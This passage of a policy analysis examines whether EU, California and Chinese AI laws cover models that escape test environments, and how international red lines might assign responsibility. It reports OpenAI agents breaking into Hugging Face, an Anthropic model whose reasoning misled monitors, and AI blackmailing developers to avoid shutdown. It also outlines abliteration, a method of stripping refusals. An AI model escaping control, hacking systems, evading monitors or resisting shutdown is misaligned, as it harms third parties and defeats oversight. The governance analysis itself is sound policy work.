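California's law handles internal models more directly, because it applies to companies that train large models whether or not they release them. A large frontier developer's framework must explain how the company reviews risks before using a frontier model extensively in-house, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. All of this is in the text of the statute, as reproduced by AGORA.

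These summaries are confidential. The law exempts them from public-records requests, and within the Office only staff with a specific need may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of internal models, but late amendments replaced that requirement with the summaries, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

The duty also covers whatever assessments the company makes, but sets no standard for how thorough they must be. Arnold and Llerena warn that rules of this kind reward a company for making a weak assessment or none. The company must carry out any assessment it promises in its framework, which provides some protection, but it chooses what to promise.

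An outside test doesn't trigger SB 53's public model report, so a developer can give an unreleased model to a testing partner without publishing anything.

### Why the incidents fell outside SB 53

Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. Arnold and Llerena applied the conditions for the fourth kind to OpenAI's incident, based on the facts known in July. They thought that the models might have used deception and that the test was arguably not designed to provoke it, since its purpose was to measure hacking skill. They considered the increase in catastrophic risk hardest to show, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

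Anthropic's incidents fit the fourth category less well, since the company found no concealment. It did find weak signs that Mythos 5's internal state did not match its stated belief that it was in a simulation. The model's reasoning also misled some new monitors that Anthropic later tried on the transcript. One could call that a deceptive technique, but the reading would be strained, and someone would still have to show that catastrophic risk had increased.

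Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to the fourth category, which is that a company often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive, or what its behaviour implies about catastrophic risk, until someone has investigated. The law therefore requires a report only after an investigation, even though the report might be what starts one. They would make the loss of control over a model reportable even when nobody is hurt. California's legislature did the opposite in its late amendments, which also limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm.

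SB 53 also requires reports only about frontier models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, as its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If a model in one of these incidents was below that figure, Anthropic would have had no duty to report that incident even if someone had died. The statute only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

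The Office of Emergency Services confirmed at a hearing on 10 August that OpenAI's incident fell below the reporting threshold. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover Anthropic's incidents either, though that is the newspaper's own conclusion, not a state ruling. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation of the OpenAI hack.

From 1 January 2027, the Office must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If it applies the same threshold to the summary, the first one will leave out the incidents that started the debate.

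### China's limit to public services

Article 2 of China's interim measures exempts generative AI that isn't offered as a service to the public, so the measures don't apply to a company testing a model on its own servers. The filing rules for recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis also apply only to services. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in mainland China, so the Cyberspace Administration had no filing to suspend or cancel.

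A Chinese developer that had the same accident would be in much the same position until it launched a product. Officials testing the product before launch might notice a dangerous tendency, but their tests seem to focus on content. None of the three regulations clearly requires the company to mention an earlier break-in.

Many models never reach that stage. Bit Wise cites an estimate from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that China had 305 models in May 2024, of which only about 45% had completed the filing. Academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to offer them to the public. Bit Wise also suggests that some companies might launch abroad while they wait for approval at home.

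*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists China and the EU as the only jurisdictions that had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025, two months before California adopted its own. But the closest duty in China's interim measures, in Article 14, concerns illegal content that a provider discovers in its service. It would not cover a model that left a test environment and attacked another company without producing anything for a user to read.

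### Companies and running copies

All three laws place their duties on legal persons, usually companies, and not on individual running copies of a model. This makes sense for penalties, because a copy has no money and may exist for less than two days. Anthropic's four incidents consisted of seven test runs, each with one copy working for roughly 10 to 34 hours. In OpenAI's incident, about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local. In all of these incidents, a regulator could question or fine only the company.

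However, a company can only report what it knows about its copies. SB 53's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, which can be long after it happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its tests and found three incidents. It didn't find a fourth, from January 2026, until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. The Next Web reports that outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered what OpenAI's agents had done to the German website. SB 53 doesn't specify how hard a developer must look for incidents, so a company that keeps poor records may find and report fewer of them.

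Open weights make discovery even harder. If a copy of A's model running on someone's private server attacks a hospital, A has no transcripts to search and may never learn that the copy existed.

The laws leave different gaps. The AI Act is weakest on models that a company never releases, SB 53 on break-ins that injure nobody and on models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and China's rules on everything that happens before a public launch. One model can fall into a gap in each law. Suppose a company trains its largest model so far with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps it for its own experiments. During a test, the model breaks into a hospital's network and a patient is injured. SB 53 doesn't apply because the model is too small, and China's three regulations don't apply because there is no public service. The AI Act applies only if the Commission's view of escaped models prevails, or if a court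 reads Recital 97 as broadly as possible.

Ordinary law would still apply. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Such a claim can be brought whether or not a model meets a compute threshold or a product has launched. But it comes after the damage, and the court may have to decide how a law written for people who break into computers applies to a company whose software did so without being told to.

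## What the three laws suggest for international red lines

None of the three laws clearly penalises a company whose model escapes a test environment and breaks into someone else's computers. Proposals for international red lines often target such behaviour. Most describe it fairly carefully but are much vaguer about which person or company would be held responsible.

### Whom the proposals bind

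The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from China and the West. Their proposal, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), contains five red lines. No AI system should:

- be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless people give "explicit human approval" and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
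- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The red line on power-seeking forbids only *actions*, but the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid an *ability*, so a developer could cross them by building a capable enough model, even if the model never misbehaved. Developers may well have crossed the line on cyberattacks already, before any state has adopted it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited financial damage, but models with their skills may well be able to do serious damage.

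All five red lines are rules for software, and governments cannot fine software. Only the scientists' enforcement plan assigns duties to developers and governments. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. Governments would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds.

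The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, has much broader support. Two non-profits run it, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. Its more than 300 prominent signatories include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. They want governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, so that "all advanced AI providers are accountable to shared thresholds". The Call defines neither "advanced" nor "provider". If "provider" had the same meaning as in the AI Act, a company that kept its most powerful model in-house might not count as a provider.

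The campaign endorses no particular red line but gives ten examples, six about how people use AI and four about how AI behaves. The verbs in the four behavioural examples determine when a developer would be in breach:

| Behaviour | What the example would prohibit | Could a developer be in breach before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to develop weapons of mass destruction | Deployment | Only if internal use counts as deployment |
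| Replicating or greatly improving itself without human authorisation | Development and deployment | Yes |
| Being impossible to terminate once people lose control | Development | Yes |
| Disrupting critical infrastructure through cyberattacks | "Uncontrolled release" | Unclear if the agent escapes by itself |

Even if the agents in the Hugging Face incident had been able to disrupt critical infrastructure, OpenAI could have argued under the last example that it had not released anything.

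*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a civil society article on the OECD's AI policy site, goes furthest in assigning responsibility. It says that red lines on uses should limit the people who deploy and use AI, while red lines on behaviour should apply to a system's design and require developers to prove that it complies. This is close to the AI Act's division between deployers and providers, but the proposal leaves out companies that modify a model after the original developer has proved it safe.

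### What states had agreed by December 2026

Governments have been more cautious than the scientists and campaigners. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but the statement doesn't forbid any behaviour.

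In November, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It makes everyone in the AI industry responsible "based on their role in this ecosystem", but doesn't define the roles. In one unusually specific commitment, developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use", a period that the AI Act and China's rules mostly don't cover. But the promise is voluntary, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA complained the declaration was too weak, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

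Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the elements he wants, none of which is a prohibition, including common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants states to develop the framework within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI systems, and repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That treaty could contain a red line, but it would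 apply to weapons rather than commercial models.

The Global Call's deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. Its organisers had hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would launch them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance next meets in May 2027, the last session its mandate covers.

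At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the major powers want different things. At a Security Council meeting that month, the American representative said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, while Russia's wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. An American executive order from June lets developers voluntarily give the government early access to models, and expressly disclaims mandatory licensing. China is building a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries have signed an agreement to establish.

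Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested at the same Security Council meeting that states start smaller, with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also suggested that they build systems to verify compliance (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

### Whether disclosure laws are a guide to bans

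Most of what the three laws require is testing, documents, filings and reports, so they may seem to offer little guidance for drafting a ban. SB 53 is an especially weak precedent because it is a state law that binds no national government, and the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. It also contains no red lines. A large developer could release a dangerous model without violating SB 53 if it was honest about the risks and followed its own framework.

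The EU and China do have outright prohibitions, however. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices, including nudification. Lawmakers wanted to stop fake nudes without banning image generators, so they prohibited supplying a general-purpose system without adequate safeguards. This shows how an absolute ban can become a duty to take precautions when it is applied to general-purpose systems. A red line on weapons would face the same difficulty, because much of the biology that makes a model useful to vaccine researchers would also be useful to a weapon-maker.

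China's interim measures on generative AI forbid certain content, such as incitement to overthrow the government, and officials check models for it before a public launch. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* treats this as a prohibition in practice, because the provider has to show before launch that its model will not produce the banned content. This requirement is the closest the three laws come to the burden of proof that IDAIS wants to put on developers. But a few thousand test questions and a list of blocked keywords would reveal little about whether an agent would copy itself to another server if it could.

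The EU and Chinese examples answer only part of the objection. They concern what companies supply, how people use it and what it generates. None of the three laws bans a model simply because it can replicate or resist being shut down. The laws also offer little help with military red lines. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the other two laws are aimed at companies, whereas a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would most obviously bind the states that own them.

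### Who answers for a model's behaviour

Suppose that states adopt the scientists' red line on copying. Company A trains a model, company B trains it further, and company C gives it tools and a system prompt. An employee of company D tells the resulting agent to keep working whatever happens, and the agent rents a server and copies itself there. An AI system has clearly crossed the line, but a prosecutor can't tell from the rule which of the four companies to charge.

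The exception for "explicit human approval" has the same problem, because it doesn't specify whose approval counts. If anyone's approval were enough, a thief could make the copying lawful by ordering a stolen model to do it. To close that loophole, the drafters would have to say who has authority over the system. So a red line on behaviour seems to need to name who must comply with it, even if the behaviour is perfectly defined.

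A treaty lawyer might reply that national law should settle who counts as a "developer". The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states and requires each of them to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty bans. It leaves each state to decide which employees of a chemical firm are criminally liable. A treaty on red lines could work the same way, whereas negotiating a shared definition of "developer" might delay for years a ban that nearly every state supports.

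This reply is convincing for red lines on uses, because somebody has to make a chemical weapon and somebody has to direct an AI system to design one. It is less convincing for behaviour that nobody chose. When an agent copies itself unprompted, no person has committed the forbidden act, so the law has to attribute it to someone. One state might choose the developer, another might choose the operator, and a third might decide that nobody was at fault. A treaty could require each state to attribute the act to someone but let the state decide whom.

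Holding only one company responsible would also have a drawback, because the others might take less care. The nudification ban avoids this by covering both providers and deployers, with a different test for each. A red line on copying could similarly hold the developer responsible for missing safeguards and the operator responsible for reckless instructions.

### Borrowing a trigger from one of the three laws

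If states want some developers to prove in advance that their models are safe, they need a trigger that identifies those developers. Copying one from an existing law would save time but give the treaty the same gap as that law. A threshold of 10^26 training operations would miss strong models trained with less compute. A trigger based on placing a model on the market would leave it unclear whether the treaty covers models that a company never sells, and one based on offering a public service would miss everything before launch.

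A numerical threshold would probably also be harder to keep current in a treaty than in a statute. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect more than four years after it opened for signature. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations to train at signature would need about 1.2 × 10^24 four years later (10^26 / 3^4). The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold by itself, and California reviews its definitions every year. A treaty could put the figure in an annex and let a technical body revise it, but a government that wants to decide its own controls might not accept that.

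A prohibition itself doesn't seem to need a threshold. Article 5 of the AI Act sets no minimum for compute or revenue, so a start-up that supplies a nudification app breaks the law just as a large company does. Similarly, if it is too dangerous for an AI system to replicate without authorisation, the size of the company that built it shouldn't matter.

States could hardly demand proof of compliance in advance from everyone, since a student who fine-tunes a small model at home cannot produce the sort of safety case that a nuclear plant's operator does. It would make more sense to apply the ban to everyone and use the threshold only to decide who must prove compliance beforehand. A gap in the threshold would then do less damage, because a company below it would still be liable if its model crossed the red line.

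However, liability may come too late. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. A test that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, proposed in September has the same problem. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, Türk considers an AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off. Regulators who used this test could reliably identify a dangerous model, but only after it had escaped or blackmailed its developers.

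### Modified copies

In the Paris Declaration, developers "acknowledge the risk posed by the removal or circumvention of safeguards, including abliteration", but they don't commit to any specific step against it. Abliteration removes a model's refusals with almost no computation. Someone runs the model on some harmful and some harmless requests, then compares the numbers it computes internally for each group to find a pattern strongly associated with refusing. They then edit the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern.

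Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 500 requests of 50 tokens each would take

2 × (8 × 10^9) × (500 × 50) = 4 × 10^14 operations.

The 8-billion-parameter model behind the pharmacy's chatbot took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, so the modification used less than a billionth of the original compute. If a treaty copied the Commission's one-third rule, whoever modified the model would have none of a provider's duties. Even if the treaty required the original developer to prove that its model stayed within the red lines, anyone could change the model in an afternoon so that the proof no longer applied. A treaty therefore needs some rule for modified models.

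A treaty could easily set a limit on the compute used to modify a model as a share of the compute used to train it originally, but an outsider would struggle to check that share. An inspector cannot read either figure from the finished weights. A cloud company's records show how long a customer's chips ran but not necessarily which model they were training. Even honest estimates are imprecise. If each figure can be off by 30%, a company whose true share was 33% could report anything from about 18% to 62%. California's annual review of SB 53 is supposed to favour definitions that outsiders can verify, and verification matters even more between rival states, which have little reason to trust each other's companies.

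A behavioural test would measure whether the modified model crosses the line, which is what the treaty is about. But the tester needs access to the model, and governments and companies have not agreed on how much. The leaders who signed the September statement want evaluators to have "sufficient access". In Paris, developers promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A state would also have to let foreign inspectors examine some of its companies' most valuable secrets.

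Even with full access, a tester can't prove that a model will never cross a red line. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about once in 1,000 similar situations. At that rate, a model that handles a million requests a day could still cross the red line up to 1,000 times daily. Users who look for ways around the safeguards will succeed more often than random trials suggest. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concludes that developers of today's language models "probably" cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line.

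Access is a much smaller obstacle when the modifier publishes the altered weights, because anyone can download and test them. States could then forbid anyone to publish weights that fail an agreed test, without having to decide whether a modification had created a new model. The ban would be simpler than the Commission's rule and would cover abliteration. Sites that host models could help enforce it, and the largest, Hugging Face, has signed the Paris Declaration. The ban wouldn't cover a copy that somebody modifies and keeps on a private server, where neither a compute share nor a behavioural test is of much use.

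Open weights also complicate the red line on termination. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* gives the example of prohibiting systems that cannot be shut down immediately if people lose control of them. Read literally, this could stop a developer from publishing the weights of a powerful model, because the developer cannot switch off copies on other people's machines. The Paris signatories avoided the problem by promising to shut down only operations within their control, which leaves nobody clearly responsible for the other copies. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments that buy access to AI to be able to cut it off in an emergency, allAfrica reports. That could work for a model customers use over the internet, but not for one they have already downloaded.

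### A shared result or a shared definition

The EU, California and China had different reasons for choosing what and whom to regulate, and they are unlikely to change those choices for a treaty. Governments could instead agree only on which result to forbid. They could promise, for example, that no AI system on their territory will copy itself to other computers without authorisation. The EU could enforce this against providers, and China against companies that run AI services. If Congress passed a law, the United States could enforce it against large developers.

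Much of the diplomacy already points this way. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* expects a treaty to set the prohibitions, governments to write them into national law and an international body to verify compliance. The Paris signatories promised to follow safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the summit, Guterres said in Barbados that there is no single model for managing AI risk, but he also wanted comparable evaluations and uniform terminology.

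A model can pass through several countries without anyone becoming responsible for it. Suppose company A trains a model and publishes the weights in a country that regulates only public AI services. Company B removes the safeguards in a country that regulates only companies whose own training runs exceed 10^26 operations. Company C uses the modified model internally in a country that regulates only systems on the market. The model then copies itself to servers in a fourth country. All four governments have written the red line into their laws, but none can penalise anyone. Companies could also move to whichever country had the most convenient definition.

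A single definition of the duty-bearer would prevent this, if states could agree on one. The OECD's experience is discouraging, since it repeatedly changed its account of an AI "model" within five years, even though nobody's liability depended on it. A treaty definition would face the same changes in technology and be harder to revise. Most participants would also have to rewrite their own laws, and the United States might have to create the kind of mandatory regime that the June executive order disclaims.

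States need some shared definitions, because they have to know what result they have forbidden. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* compares two of the scientists' red lines. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, so it should be fairly easy to define. Power-seeking is much harder, since an agent that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its task. The article suggests describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then using cases to narrow the area between them. If each country drew these boundaries for itself, the same model could comply with the treaty in one country and violate it in another.

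The best compromise may be for states to share a definition of the forbidden result and a method of testing for it, while each chooses its own regulated unit. A backstop for models that cross borders could require each state to make somebody responsible for every AI system that a company develops, hosts or operates on its territory. In the example above, A, B and C would all have duties, as would the company that owns the servers in the fourth country. Some companies would answer to several governments for the same model, but that seems less dangerous than having nobody responsible for it.

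Such a treaty would still need a way to deal with states that implemented it badly. The scientists at IDAIS propose making access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. French President Emmanuel Macron similarly suggested in Barbados that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they can sell in a market. Either measure would put pressure on countries that depend on exporting AI, but that pressure would be much weaker without the United States and China, which have the largest AI companies and large markets of their own.

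Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons would avoid most of these problems. The ban covers a use of AI, so there is usually a person to prosecute, and it matters little whether a country regulates models, services or companies. But the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states from developing these weapons, with or without AI, so the new agreement would mainly add verification. A red line on self-replication would add much more to existing law, but states would have to agree on far more before they could enforce it.
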